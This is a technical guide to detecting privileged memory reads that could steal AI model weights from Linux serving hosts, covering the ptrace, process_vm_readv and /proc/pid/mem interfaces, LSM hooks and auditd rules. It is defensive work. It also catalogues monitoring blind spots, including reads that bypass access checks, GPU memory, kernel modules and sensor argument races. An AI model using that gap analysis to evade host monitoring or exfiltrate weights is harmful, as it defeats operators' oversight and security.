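# Detecting privileged reads of model-serving memory with Linux audit and runtime security tools

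## Privileged memory reads on a model-serving host

A model-serving host is a server that runs an AI model to answer requests. The model consists mostly of weights, the numbers produced by training that the server uses to compute every answer. An operator can encrypt the weights on disk and on the network, but an ordinary server must hold them unencrypted in memory to compute with them. On a standard Linux server, anyone with full administrator rights can read that memory. Two kinds of software might detect such a read: the Linux audit system, which records chosen operations, and runtime security tools, which monitor a running machine and raise alerts.

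Model weights are valuable to a thief because whoever holds a copy can run the model without paying to train it and without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. In its report on securing model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word).

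### Processes, the kernel and root

A process is a running program. Linux gives each process its own address space, a private range of memory addresses that the processor translates into locations in physical memory. The same address in two processes normally refers to different physical locations, and a process cannot address memory outside its own range.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, sets up these translations and controls memory and hardware, with full access to both. Everything else runs in user space, including the model-serving process, which holds the weights and uses them to answer requests. User-space programs must use system calls to request kernel services, such as opening a file. One user-space process can therefore read another's private memory only through the kernel, and a monitoring tool can watch for the kernel operations involved.

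A privileged memory read happens when the operating system lets another party read a process's memory because of that party's privileges. *Linux Capabilities* (2008) describes the classic Unix design, in which programs running as root, the administrator's account (user ID 0), bypass the normal access rules and can read or change any user's data. Linux divides this power into capabilities, permissions that an administrator can also grant individually. The most relevant one here is CAP_SYS_PTRACE, which lets a process inspect other users' processes. Root ordinarily has it, and a debugger or monitoring agent running under another account may have it too.

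### Three interfaces, one permission check

Linux offers three standard ways to read another process's memory:

- The system call ptrace lets one process, typically a debugger, control another and examine or change its memory.
- The system call process_vm_readv copies data directly from another process's address space into the caller's; according to the Linux man-pages' *process_vm_readv(2)*, its purpose was fast message passing between programs.
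- The file /proc/pid/mem, where "pid" stands for the number of a process, presents that process's memory as something another process can open and read, as the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_mem(5)* explains.

All three go through the same permission check, which the Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* sets out step by step. The check has a milder level for things like reading a process's environment variables and a stricter one, "attach", for more dangerous operations. Attaching with ptrace falls under the stricter level, and so do the other two routes. In simplified form the kernel proceeds like this:

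1. If the caller and the target are threads of the same process, it allows access.
2. Otherwise it compares identities. The caller's user and group IDs must match all of the target's, or the caller must hold CAP_SYS_PTRACE over the target.
3. If the target does not have the ordinary "dumpable" setting, which a process can switch off to protect itself, only a caller with CAP_SYS_PTRACE gets further.
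4. Finally the kernel consults its security modules, any of which can refuse. The one that always runs wants the caller's capabilities to include all of the target's, or again CAP_SYS_PTRACE.

A caller with CAP_SYS_PTRACE passes every step of the access check, except that an additional security module may still refuse access. One such module, Yama, exists largely to restrict ptrace and has four settings. At 0, it adds no restrictions. At 1, the default, a caller without CAP_SYS_PTRACE may attach only to its own descendants or to a process that has nominated it. At 2, only callers with CAP_SYS_PTRACE may attach. At 3, no caller may attach, not even root, and the setting can't be changed until the system reboots.

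Setting 3 prevents reads through all three interfaces. It also disables debuggers that attach to running programs, which an operator may need when a serving process hangs. Although it is the strictest setting, it only blocks access that goes through the check, and a determined administrator with root can often bypass it by loading code into the kernel or restarting the machine with other settings.

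### Host memory and GPU memory

A serving process typically loads a model by reading its weights from storage into host memory (the server's ordinary RAM) and copying them from there to GPU memory. While the process serves requests, the weights are mostly in GPU memory. Some may remain in host memory because a buffer still holds them or because the operator keeps part of a large model there to save GPU memory.

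The data a thief gets from reading the serving process's memory therefore depends on timing. A read during loading may capture a large part of the model, while one an hour later may return only remnants of it, along with users' prompts and the server's credentials. The three interfaces above give access to the process's own address space, which ordinarily doesn't include GPU memory.

Weights on a GPU are not automatically safe from the host, because the GPU's driver runs inside the host's kernel and manages that memory. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft for defending AI systems against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) to block the host from memory regions that hold sensitive data. The host should be unable to override the block "even with privileged access". They regard current commercial chips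 as falling short of their requirements. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, memory isolation depends on more than the accelerator. It also needs a trusted execution environment in the host's main processor, which is a hardware-protected area that the operating system cannot read. On a host without such protection, a privileged reader can still reach weights on the GPU, but by a different route that leaves a different trace.

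### What the kernel promises

*The Linux Kernel threat model*, which the kernel's developers wrote in 2026 for the Linux kernel documentation, describes what Linux does and does not protect. Linus Torvalds, the kernel's lead maintainer, merged it as part of a set of changes during work on version 7.1. According to the merge note, Willy Tarreau wrote the new text on security bugs, and the maintainers added it in the hope that some bug reporters would read it.

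By default, Linux does not let ordinary users access the memory pages of another user's process or use ptrace on it, and users without CAP_SYS_PTRACE may not observe what other users' processes do. A bug that breaks either guarantee is a security breach.

The kernel's policy for sorting bug reports does not count an action as a vulnerability if the user already has the privileges it requires. It also excludes "anything performed by the root user in the initial namespace", meaning root on the host itself. A patch by the documentation maintainer, Jonathan Corbet, made clear that CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a very broad administrative capability, is not the only all-powerful one. The policy does not claim that reads by root are harmless. But if an administrator copies a model out of memory with the standard interfaces, the kernel has worked as designed and its developers have nothing to patch.

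### Four kinds of reader

How much a defender can hope to see depends on where the reader stands in relation to the kernel.

The weakest reader is an unprivileged process, such as a compromised web application on the same host or a job in a container, which is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system that still shares the host's kernel. The kernel's guarantees are aimed at this reader, but they separate users, so they leave a gap for a process that runs under the same account as the model server. Yama's default setting narrows this gap. Sandboxing can widen it again, because when a process creates its own user namespace (a scope within which accounts and capabilities have their own meaning), certain outside processes of the same account gain full capabilities over it, as the Linux man-pages warn. If an operator grants a container CAP_SYS_PTRACE over the host's processes,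 the container is effectively privileged.

A user-space root attacker has full administrator rights but has not run code of their own inside the kernel. They may be an intruder who has gained root, or an insider whose job gives them the root password. RAND grades security in five levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each level should withstand. SL3 is the first level to include insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. On a standard host, a user-space root attacker passes the permission check but still has to make system calls, which can be observed.

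A kernel-level attacker runs code inside the kernel or can change the kernel's memory. Tampere University's *Attacker model*, from a course on operating-system security, lists a malicious driver or kernel module (code loaded into the running kernel) among its kinds of attack. Such code can read memory without making a system call, and it works at the same level as the monitoring, so whether any tool's output can still be trusted is a separate question. An attacker with root may be able to reach this level by loading a module, which root's privileges allow and the Linux kernel documentation does not treat as a breach. Many GPU servers also run a vendor's driver from outside the official kernel source. The kernel documentation's threat model excludes such modules and refers their bugs to the vendor.

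The last kind of reader is below or outside the operating system. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can ordinarily see the memory of the machines it hosts. Firmware starts before Linux. A device with direct memory access can read RAM without going through the processor. Under the kernel's threat model, hardware is assumed to behave as specified, and attacks that use physical access or special direct-memory-access equipment are out of scope unless the administrator has configured a defence such as an IOMMU, a unit that limits which memory a device can reach. Linux takes no part in these reads, so a Linux tool on the host has little or nothing to record.

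### Preventing, recording, alerting, proving

A standard host therefore does not stop a user-space attacker with root from reading the memory, so the defender has to detect the read. Detection involves recording the read, alerting someone while they can still act, and proving afterwards that it happened. Proof is the hardest of the three because an investigator needs a record that remains believable even though the suspect had root on the machine that wrote it. A host can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. For example, an audit record may sit unread for a month, and an alert may prove nothing later if the only evidence behind it is on a disk the attacker controlled.

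How quickly an alert must arrive depends on how fast data can leave the host. For SL4, RAND calls for hardware that caps all continuous output from the protected environment, and suggests a yearly total of perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights. At that rate, copying the full weights out over the network would take twenty years. RAND warns that a thief may be content with 4 bits per weight, which would cut the time to five years for a model stored at 16 bits. An alert that arrives a day late is still very useful with such a cap in place. On a public-facing server without one, the defender has far less time, possibly less than the on-call engineer needs to log in.

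### What current guidance asks for

At RAND's first security level, SL1, the organisation logs which account accessed the weights, or the storage that holds them, and when. At SL2, it records all sensitive interactions, including direct access to the weights, in an append-only store. SL3 adds automated anomaly detection, manual review of samples, and frequent comparison of security-relevant software against a protected reference copy. SL4 adds hardware protection against log editing, for example through a one-way link to an isolated network, and an alert on any interaction outside a small set of well-understood behaviours.

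A memory read by root fits RAND's SL2 definition of a sensitive interaction well enough, but the anomalies RAND describes at SL3 are mostly things like jumps in throughput, long connections and odd model outputs. A local read produces none of these until the thief starts moving the data off the machine.

Newer RAND guidance covers this point in less detail. Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, list controls for each phase of a system's life. The table for deployed model weights has 19 entries, including encryption at rest and in transit, role-based access, integrity checks, network segmentation and badge systems, but none calls for logging access to the weights, in memory or anywhere else. For live systems, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* calls for regular monitoring and auditing of interactions with the model's interface, but a root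 user can read memory without using that interface. The closest this newer guidance comes to addressing such reads is a preventive measure in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, which include encrypting data in use through confidential computing based on trusted execution environments. In 2024, RAND described that technology for GPUs as nascent and possibly not ready for production.

Thiergart and colleagues also focus mostly on prevention, but they do want tamper-evident logs, which show whether anyone has altered them, for continuously checking what code the accelerators run. Their draft has little on auditing the host, but this is weak evidence of their views on it because the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

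The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* cautions that monitoring techniques that work in enterprise IT may be infeasible at the throughput AI requires. The concern seems strongest for tools that inspect all traffic. Reads of one process's memory by another should be much rarer, provided that debuggers, profilers and the serving software do not generate them constantly. The guidance does not specify which events on a Linux host count as "access to the weights", so the operator has to work that out.

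## What trace each kind of memory read leaves

A monitoring tool can record a memory read only at a hook point, a place in the kernel's code where the tool can attach and receive an event. A read is observable if it must pass a hook point to reach the data. Observability depends on the route the read takes to the data, so a read may be observable even on a host with no monitor installed.

*Hook points*, part of the documentation for the runtime security tool Tetragon, describes two kinds of hook point inside the kernel. A kprobe can attach to any kernel function, but it may stop working after an upgrade because functions change between kernel versions. A tracepoint, a fixed marker in the kernel's source, is more stable but exists only where a kernel developer has added one. Tools such as Tetragon use both through eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel.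 They can also attach at an LSM hook, where the kernel calls its security modules (Linux Security Modules) to check whether to allow an operation.

### The path of one read

The system call process_vm_readv is the easiest route to follow, because one call does the whole job. The caller supplies the number of the target process, a list of address ranges to read there, and a list of its own buffers to fill. In Christopher Yeoh's *linux/mm/process_vm_access.c*, the kernel source file for this call, the work runs in this order:

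1. The request enters the kernel. The process number arrives as a plain value, but the two lists are still in the caller's memory and the kernel has only their addresses.
2. The kernel copies both lists into its own memory and rejects malformed ones.
3. It looks up the target. Containers can have their own numbering of processes, and the kernel uses the caller's numbering, so process 10 inside a container may not be process 10 on the host.
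4. It runs the access check at the stricter "attach" level, which ends at the LSM hook.
5. It copies the data one memory page at a time. It holds at most 1,024 of the target's pages in place at once, which is 4 MiB with ordinary 4 KiB pages, and repeats until it has finished.
6. It returns the number of bytes it copied, or an error.

An event at step 1 shows only an attempt. The target may not exist, the access check may fail, and a request for zero bytes returns before the kernel looks up the target. Even a permitted call may copy less than requested, because the kernel doesn't check the target's addresses until just before it copies from them, according to the Linux man-pages. The amount of data copied is known only at step 6. A large call may repeat the copying loop in step 5 hundreds of times, but it passes the access check only once.

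### Three interfaces, three moments

All three standard interfaces use the same access check, but at different moments.

With ptrace, the kernel calls the access-check hook when the reader attaches, but not on later reads. In Torvalds's *linux/kernel/ptrace.c*, the kernel only confirms on each later read that the reader is still tracing the target and, if the target has switched off its "dumpable" setting, that the reader has the necessary capability. Each read is still a ptrace system call, so a sensor (the part of a monitoring tool that runs on the host and produces events) can record it at system call entry.

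Reading through ptrace also disturbs the target. Most ptrace commands work only on a stopped thread, according to the Linux man-pages. The older way to attach, PTRACE_ATTACH, stops the thread. The newer PTRACE_SEIZE leaves it running, but the tracer must still stop it before reading. On a busy model server, an engineer might notice the stall in a graph of response times before anyone looks at a security log.

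Tracing can also start without an attach request. A program can ask its parent to trace it, which is how a debugger usually starts a program. The kernel then calls a different LSM hook, security_ptrace_traceme. A monitor that covers only attachment would miss someone who restarts the model server under a debugger, although the restart itself should attract attention.

The kernel runs the access check, including the security hook, on every process_vm_readv call. The target process keeps running during the read.

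The file /proc/pid/mem used to work similarly. The kernel checked permission on every read, and a process had to be tracing another to read its memory. Torvalds's kernel source change, *proc*, moved the check to when the file is opened. The open file now holds a reference to the target's memory, and later reads use that reference without repeating the check. Kernel code from August 2026 still checks permission when the file is opened; syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026), a log from an automated kernel-testing system, reproduces that code.

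Once a process has opened the file, it reads the data through ordinary read calls. Each call's event contains a small number that identifies the open file, along with a buffer and a length, so it looks much like the event for reading a log file. To recognise it, the monitor has to track which number belongs to which file in each process. A program can also pass an open file to another process, so the process that reads the memory may not be the one that passed the check. The kernel also calls its security modules on ordinary file reads, but monitoring that hook produces an event for nearly every file read on the machine, and few operators could record them all.

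### The shared hook and its two modes

The access check ends at an LSM hook called security_ptrace_access_check. This is the most useful single place for a defender to watch, because a successful read of another process using any of the three interfaces must pass this hook at least once, except in a ptrace session that the target itself requested. The kernel gives the hook the target process and the mode of access. A monitor can add the caller's identity, since the caller is the process running at that moment.

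The hook receives no addresses, lengths or anything else that identifies the interface used. It also can't distinguish reads from writes, because calls that change another process's memory go through the same check at the same level. To determine the kind of access, a monitor must match the hook's event with a system call event from the same process.

The mode distinguishes events worth investigating from the many routine ones. Reading /proc/pid/stat, a file of basic facts about a process, also triggers the access check, but at the less strict "read" level. If this check fails, the kernel only blanks some fields, and it marks the check so that a failure doesn't create an audit record. Health monitors and process-listing tools read files like this all day, so a detection tool that raised an alert every time the hook ran would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

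The "read" level also covers /proc/pid/maps, which lists a process's memory regions, according to *proc_pid_maps(5)* in the Linux man-pages. Someone looking for weights in a large address space will probably read that list first. Profilers read it too, so the access is weak evidence by itself, but it is somewhat stronger when an attach-level event follows a second later.

The kernel combines the level with a second flag that determines which of the caller's identities it compares. Attaching with ptrace and calling process_vm_readv both use the caller's real user ID, while /proc/pid/mem uses the ID that governs file access, so the combined values differ. The filter should test only the part of the value that means "attach", because matching one exact value will catch some interfaces and miss others.

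The boundary between the levels could also change. The Linux kernel's *mm,procfs* (2025), a change by Andrii Nakryiko, lets profilers with the capability CAP_PERFMON read /proc/pid/maps and similar files without the far more powerful CAP_SYS_PTRACE. This helps defenders because fewer legitimate programs need the power to read every process's memory. Nakryiko also remarked that the "read" level would seem more reasonable for process_vm_readv, but left that question for later. If the kernel's developers ever made that change, a monitor that looks only for "attach" would stop reporting process_vm_readv without an error. Operators can check for this by repeating a test read after each kernel upgrade.

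The monitor records failed attempts less consistently. The hook runs last in the access check, so when an ordinary user tries to read another user's process, the request normally fails before reaching the hook. The monitor would record root's successful read but miss the failed attempts before it. Those failures do appear as error codes when the system calls return.

A process does not trigger the hook when it accesses its own memory. An attacker who runs code inside the model-serving process, perhaps through a malicious library, can therefore read the weights with ordinary processor instructions and no system call. A monitor may detect the library being loaded or the stolen data leaving, but the read itself produces no event.

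### The argument race

A sensor at system call entry reads the arguments before the kernel acts on them. Some arguments are pointers to text or lists in the program's own memory, and another thread of the program may change that memory after the sensor reads it but before the kernel does. The sensor then reports a different request from the one the kernel carries out. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

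*Tracee's Security Model*, Aqua Security's document on its runtime security tool Tracee, describes a program that asks to run /bin/ls. After Tracee records that path, the program replaces it with /bin/bash, and the kernel runs bash. Aqua recommends collecting events from LSM hooks, where the kernel checks the object it will actually use, and comparing them with what Tracee first recorded, since a mismatch is itself a sign of an attack.

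How much this race can falsify depends on the interface. For the system call event that Tracee collects, Aqua Security's *process_vm_readv* describes the process number and the lengths of the two address lists as coming from the kernel, and the lists themselves as coming from user space. A race could therefore falsify the record of which addresses the caller read, but not the process number. It could falsify even less with ptrace, because the target and the address are both plain numbers.

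The file /proc/pid/mem is much more exposed to tampering because its path is text in the caller's memory. An event recorded at system call entry could show a harmless file while the kernel opens the model server's memory. A monitor can avoid this by attaching to security_file_open, the LSM hook for opening files, which runs after the kernel has found the file. The alert in Aqua Security's *Procfs Mem Access* works this way and reports the path and the process IDs of both reader and target.

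System call events are still useful alongside LSM hooks. The access-check hook reliably identifies the target of a read, but not how much was read. The system call's return value gives that amount, and the caller can't falsify it by changing the call's arguments, because the kernel produces it.

### File operations without a system call each

Most programs open and read files with one system call per operation. With io_uring, a newer Linux interface, a program places its requests in a queue shared with the kernel. One system call can submit a batch of requests, and in one mode a kernel thread collects them without further system calls. A sensor that monitors only the usual system calls for opening and reading files will not record files being opened or read through io_uring.

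For memory reads, this applies mainly to /proc/pid/mem, because it is a file. The other two interfaces are system calls. This also applies to the weight files on disk.

Tool makers can respond by attaching deeper in the kernel. A file opened through io_uring still goes through the kernel's ordinary code for opening files, so the file-open hook and the access check both apply. Tetragon can attach to internal kernel functions that io_uring and the ordinary system calls share, and its documentation lists io_uring tracepoints among those available on a typical kernel. Aqua Security recommends LSM events because of the argument race, but the advice works equally well here. Older policies built around the system calls for opening files don't gain this coverage until someone rewrites them. Operators whose software doesn't need io_uring can also disable it on recent kernels.

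### How many events 140 gigabytes make

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters stored at 2 bytes each, so its weights take up 140 GB. Suppose also that the weights are all in the server's ordinary RAM, as they might be during loading, and that a user-space attacker with root wants all of them.

Linux's read and similar system calls transfer at most 2,147,479,552 bytes per call, according to the Linux man-pages' *read(2)*. The manual page for process_vm_readv doesn't mention this limit, but the kernel's source shows that it applies. Yeoh's code passes the caller's list of buffers to a shared function in the Linux kernel's *iov iter* source, which caps their total size at MAX_RW_COUNT. This constant is the largest signed 32-bit integer rounded down to a whole memory page, according to the definition quoted in a mailing-list message, *read() wont allow me to read files larger than 2 gig*.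 With 4 KiB pages, that is 2,147,479,552 bytes. Copying stops when the buffers are full, so no single call can exceed the limit.

Dividing 140 billion bytes by that figure gives about 65.2, so 66 calls to process_vm_readv are enough. They pass the access-check hook 66 times. With /proc/pid/mem the attacker passes it once, at opening, and then needs at least 66 ordinary reads. With ptrace they also pass it once, but ptrace's basic read command returns a single machine word, or 8 bytes on a 64-bit server, so the same theft would take 17.5 billion system calls. (Nobody would do this. A reader who had attached with ptrace would switch to one of the faster interfaces for the bulk of the data.)

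The event count varies just as much within one interface, depending on the size of each read. If the attacker read 4 KiB at a time with process_vm_readv, copying the model would take about 34 million calls instead of 66. A debugger that inspects a few hundred variables could easily generate more events than an attacker who copies the entire model in 66 calls.

An alert threshold based on the sum of the return values works far better than one based on the number of events, because a debugger doesn't normally make 66 calls that each return 2 GB. The sum is easy to compute for process_vm_readv, but for /proc/pid/mem the monitor has to match each read to the earlier call that opened the file.

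Copying 140 GB within RAM takes 14 seconds at 10 GB per second, a plausible rate for a modern server. A person who responds to the first event will usually be too late to stop the copying, but may still have time to keep the data from leaving the machine.

### Reads that bypass the access check

Some reads never ask the kernel for access to another process, so the access check has no part in them.

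The simplest kind of memory read is an ordinary file read of the model's weights. Linux keeps the contents of recently used files in spare RAM, so a thief who opens the weight file may get the weights from memory without touching the serving process. Opening the file triggers the file-open hook, but the event looks like the server loading its own model unless the monitor also checks which program opened it.

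Similarly, if several worker processes use one copy of the weights in shared memory, another process with permission may be able to map that region into its own address space and then read the data without system calls. Such regions also appear as files under /proc/pid/map_files. The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_map_files(5)* puts access to these files at the "read" level, so a monitor that keeps only attach-level events would discard the record of that access.

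When a process crashes, the kernel may save its memory to a file, called a core dump, or pass it to a crash-reporting program. The kernel reads the memory itself, so there is no access check. A large dump from the model server is an obvious sign to look for, but copying that file later is an ordinary file read. Root may also be able to read memory across the whole machine through the special file /proc/kcore. Opening it goes through the file-open hook but not the access check, and Tracee has a separate event for it.

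GPU memory is a bigger gap because it holds most of the weights while the model is serving. Edera's *GPU Runtime Security* (2025) argues that eBPF tools cannot observe it. When a program starts work on a GPU, the kernel receives a general-purpose request to the GPU's driver, which in Edera's account contains no information about the job. The GPU then reads its own memory without any system call. GPUs can also exchange data directly with one another without passing it through the host's processor or RAM.

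Edera, which sells isolation software as an alternative to such tools, somewhat overstates their limits in its article. For example, it treats closed drivers as a basic obstacle, although NVIDIA now publishes the source of its kernel modules for recent GPUs. A monitor can also record which processes open the GPU's device files, and the list should be short on a host that runs one serving program. Tetragon can also attach to functions in user-space libraries, possibly including the library that copies data to and from the GPU, but this covers only programs that use that particular copy of the library. Edera is right on its central point that none of these events shows which part of GPU memory a job read.

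Edera claims that existing tools also can't trace any events from direct memory access transfers, which make no system calls. The setup for these transfers is sometimes visible, since Tetragon's documentation lists a group of IOMMU tracepoints. But GPUs constantly use direct memory access to load weights, so even a complete record of the setup would be almost entirely legitimate traffic.

Finally, code running inside the kernel can read memory without passing any hook point, so the defender's best chance is to detect the code when it enters the kernel, for example when someone loads a kernel module.

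| Read | Hook point on the way | What the event leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ptrace, by attaching | Access-check hook (attach mode) once; system call entry for each read | At the hook, whether any read followed |
| ptrace, at the target's request | security_ptrace_traceme once; system call entry for each read | At the hook, whether any read followed |
| process_vm_readv | Access-check hook (attach mode) and system call entry and return, on every call | At the hook, the addresses and the amount |
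| /proc/pid/mem | File-open hook and access-check hook (attach mode), at opening only | The amount, unless the monitor links later reads to the opening |
| Process reading its own memory | None | Everything |
| Cached weight file | File-open hook | Any difference from normal loading, apart from the program's identity |
| Shared memory | Hooks for opening or mapping the region; access-check hook in read mode through /proc/pid/map_files | All reading after the mapping |
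| Crash dump | File-open hook when someone later reads the dump | The kernel's own reading of the memory |
| Whole-machine memory through /proc/kcore | File-open hook | Which process's memory the reader wanted |
| GPU memory | Opening of the device file; requests to the driver | What the GPU read |
| Direct memory access | Sometimes the set-up, through IOMMU tracepoints | The transfer and its purpose |
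| Code inside the kernel | None for the read; possibly the loading of the module | Everything after loading |

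## Audit rules and audit records

The Linux kernel's audit system records chosen system calls, so it can record every use of process_vm_readv and ptrace. It covers /proc/pid/mem less well, because its file rules suit ordinary files with fixed names.

### From rule to log file

An audit rule specifies which operations the kernel should record. A record reaches an investigator in these steps:

1. When the machine starts, a program called auditctl loads the rules from a file into the kernel, according to Steve Grubb's *auditd(8)* (2021), the manual page for the audit daemon.
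2. A program makes a system call, and the kernel notes the arguments.
3. When the call ends, the kernel compares it with a list of rules called the exit list. The first matching rule determines whether the kernel creates an audit record.
4. The record joins a queue in kernel memory. The manual for auditctl that Ubuntu publishes gives a default limit of 64 entries.
5. The audit daemon, auditd, is a background program in user space. It takes records from the queue and writes them to a log file, normally /var/log/audit/audit.log.
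6. If the operator has set up forwarding, a plug-in also sends each record to another machine.

The kernel creates the record at the end of the call, so the record can include the result. The delay hardly matters here because even the largest single read takes about a fifth of a second at 10 GB per second.

Two defaults can stop a correct rule from working. On many systems, the audit package installs a `never,task` rule that exempts every new process from rule matching to save a little time, and the administrator has to remove it. The kernel also can't properly audit some processes that start before the audit daemon unless the administrator adds `audit=1` to the boot options. Both problems affect a process from the moment it starts, so it is safest to reboot after fixing them.

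### A rule for process_vm_readv

Two lines cover this system call:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S process_vm_readv -F key=model_read
-a always,exit -F arch=b32 -S process_vm_readv -F key=model_read
```

- `-a always,exit` adds the rule to the end of the exit list, with the instruction to create a record whenever it matches.
- `-F arch=b64` limits the rule to calls that use the 64-bit system call interface, and `b32` to the 32-bit one.
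- `-S process_vm_readv` names the system call.
- `-F key=model_read` adds a label of the operator's choice to each record, so that an investigator can later search for it.

The two lines are necessary because the kernel identifies system calls by number, and the numbers differ between the interfaces. On an ordinary x86 server, process_vm_readv is number 310 for 64-bit programs and 347 for 32-bit ones. If the rule leaves out `arch`, auditctl looks up the 64-bit number and applies it to both. The kernel does not record 32-bit calls to process_vm_readv and records an unrelated 32-bit call instead. The rules in *Syscall Auditing in Production with Go-Audit* (2018), a practitioner's guide to a replacement for auditd, have this flaw.

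A rule can also test the first four arguments, a0 to a3, if they are plain numbers. The first argument of process_vm_readv is the target's process ID, so adding `-F a0=` with the model server's ID would limit the rule to reads of that server. But the ID changes whenever the server restarts, and a caller inside a container may use a different ID for the same process. The rule could also test the call's result to set a minimum read size, but it would then miss any theft made up of small reads. It is better to record every call and filter later, unless the host's own software uses process_vm_readv heavily. According to the Go-Audit guide, neither this call nor ptrace should ideally occur in production.

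### Rules for ptrace

A debugger makes a separate ptrace call for almost everything it does, so a rule for all of them can fill the log during one debugging session. The first argument is the type of request and the second is the target's process number, in the order that CS50's *ptrace* manual page gives. A rule can therefore select only the requests that start a session:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S ptrace -F a0=16 -F key=model_attach
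-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S ptrace -F a0=16902 -F key=model_attach
```

The value 16 is PTRACE_ATTACH and 16902 is PTRACE_SEIZE. They need separate rules because the kernel requires every field in a rule to match, and a single request can't have both values. A third rule with `a0=0` covers sessions that the target itself requests. All three rules also need 32-bit copies.

The two rules for process_vm_readv bring the total to eight. The kernel evaluates system call rules on every system call by every program, so each rule slows the whole machine slightly. Eight is not many, but an operator should still measure the slowdown on a busy server.

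These rules record the start of a ptrace session but not the reads that follow. This is usually enough for a model server, because an unexplained attachment deserves an investigation regardless of what the debugger read.

### Watching /proc/pid/mem

The audit system can also record access to files. A rule with `path` covers one file, a rule with `dir` covers a directory and everything below it, and `perm=r` limits either rule to read access.

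A `path` rule is poorly suited to watching /proc/pid/mem. It doesn't accept wildcards such as `/proc/*/mem`, so the operator would have to name the current process ID and replace the rule at every restart. According to Ubuntu's manual, the kernel also tracks a watched file by its inode, the file's internal identifier. The kernel generates the files in /proc on demand, so the inode behind a path may change even while the process runs. The manual pages don't mention /proc/pid/mem or forbid watching it, but they give no reason to expect such a watch to be reliable.

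A `dir` rule on all of /proc avoids having to specify a process number that changes. *Potential Pspy Process Monitoring Detected*, a detection from the search and security software company Elastic for a tool that spies on other users' processes, requires a read watch on /proc. Its query looks for programs opening the /proc directory itself, so it is only weak evidence that the watch works for files further down. A watch this broad would also record routine reads by health monitors and process-listing tools.

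Other fields can narrow it. Ubuntu's manual has an example that records administrators opening other users' files in /home, and an operator could adapt it to a model server that runs under its own account, here `modelsrv`:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/proc -F perm=r -F obj_uid=modelsrv -C uid!=obj_uid -F key=model_proc
```

The field `obj_uid` is the file owner's user ID, and `-C uid!=obj_uid` requires the caller to run under a different account. The kernel would record root opening the server's files in /proc, and the operator could search those records for paths ending in `/mem`. This depends on the server having its own account. If it runs as root, as programs in containers often do, the rule never matches. The rule may also fail if the server's "dumpable" setting is off, because its files in /proc then belong to root. The operator should first try the rule on a harmless test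 process and add a copy for 32-bit system calls.

Even a working rule records only that a program opened the file. The audit system excludes read and write calls from `perm` because they would overwhelm the log. Instead, it checks the type of access the program requested when it opened the file.

Auditing files opened through io_uring requires a rule on a separate list, and Grubb's *audit.rules(7)* (2023) gives an example. The fields `dir`, `path` and `perm` work only on the exit list, so an operator can't limit the io_uring rule to /proc. The rule will record every file opened through io_uring unless the operator restricts it by account or program.

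### Reading a record

The Go-Audit guide includes the audit event from a test in which its author attached the debugger gdb to a running Python program. The event has three lines, one each for the system call, the target and the caller's command line.

| Line | Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| System call | arch | c000003e | 64-bit x86 interface |
| | syscall | 101 | ptrace |
| | success, exit | yes, 0 | The attachment worked |
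| | a0 | 10 | Hexadecimal for 16, PTRACE_ATTACH |
| | a1 | 3415 | Hexadecimal for 13333, the target's process number |
| | ppid, pid | 12714, 14117 | The caller's parent and the caller |
| | auid | 0 | The account that originally logged in: root |
| | uid, euid | 0, 0 | The account the caller was running as: root |
| | tty, ses | pts11, 4918 | Terminal and login session |
| | comm, exe | gdb, /usr/bin/gdb | The caller's short name and program file |
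| | key | ptrace_attach | The label from the rule |
| Target | opid, ocomm | 13333, python | The target's process number and short name |
| | oauid, ouid | 0, 0 | The target's login identity and account |
| Command line | proctitle | Hexadecimal text | "gdb -p 13333" |

The record shows the arguments in hexadecimal, but the rule gives them in decimal, so searching the log for `a0=16` will not find this event. A process can change its own short name and command line, so `exe` is better evidence of what ran.

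The most useful field against an insider is `auid`, the login identity. The system sets it when a person logs in, and every process that person starts inherits it, even after they switch to root. If an administrator with user ID 1000 logs in, becomes root and reads the model server's memory, the record has `uid=0` but `auid=1000`.

The login identity in the guide's record is 0 because the author had logged in directly as root. If several administrators share the root password, such a record doesn't show which of them was logged in. An investigator would have to match the session number to the login record, which the audit system creates without any rule, and even that might not identify one person. An operator who wants the log to identify individuals should therefore prohibit direct root logins.

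System services have no login identity, so their records contain the number 4294967295, which means "unset". An intruder who gains root through a compromised web service would normally appear with this value too. Grubb gives a common filter for selecting human users, `-F auid>=1000 -F auid!=unset`. Adding it to the rules for memory reads would be a mistake because it would discard this intruder's records and those of anyone who logged in as root.

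Root ordinarily has the capability needed to change a login identity. The auditctl option `--loginuid-immutable` prevents any change once an identity is set, but it causes problems with some kinds of containers. The option does not affect a process that has no identity yet.

### What the record leaves out

The target line exists because the kernel's ptrace code passes the target process to the audit system by calling audit_ptrace, a function that appears in a kernel change mirrored by Nexedi. Yeoh's code for process_vm_readv doesn't call this function, so the audit record for that call identifies the target only by its process ID, in a0. The investigator needs another source to find out which program had that ID at the time.

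One advantage of the process_vm_readv record is that `exit` contains the number of bytes copied. The 66 calls needed to copy a 140 GB model would appear in the log as 65 records with `exit=2147479552` and one with `exit=413829120`. For /proc/pid/mem, `exit` is only the number the kernel assigned to the open file.

Audit records don't contain the data that was read. For process_vm_readv, they don't contain the addresses either, because the audit system records only the pointers to the address lists. An investigator may be able to prove that a named administrator's session copied 140 GB from the server's process, but must infer from the amount and the timing that the data included the weights. A copy of 200 MB is much harder to interpret, because it could be part of the model or a batch of users' prompts.

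Records may also lack information about containers. The Go-Audit guide reported in 2018 that the daemon had to run on the host and that its records didn't identify the container responsible.

### Published detections

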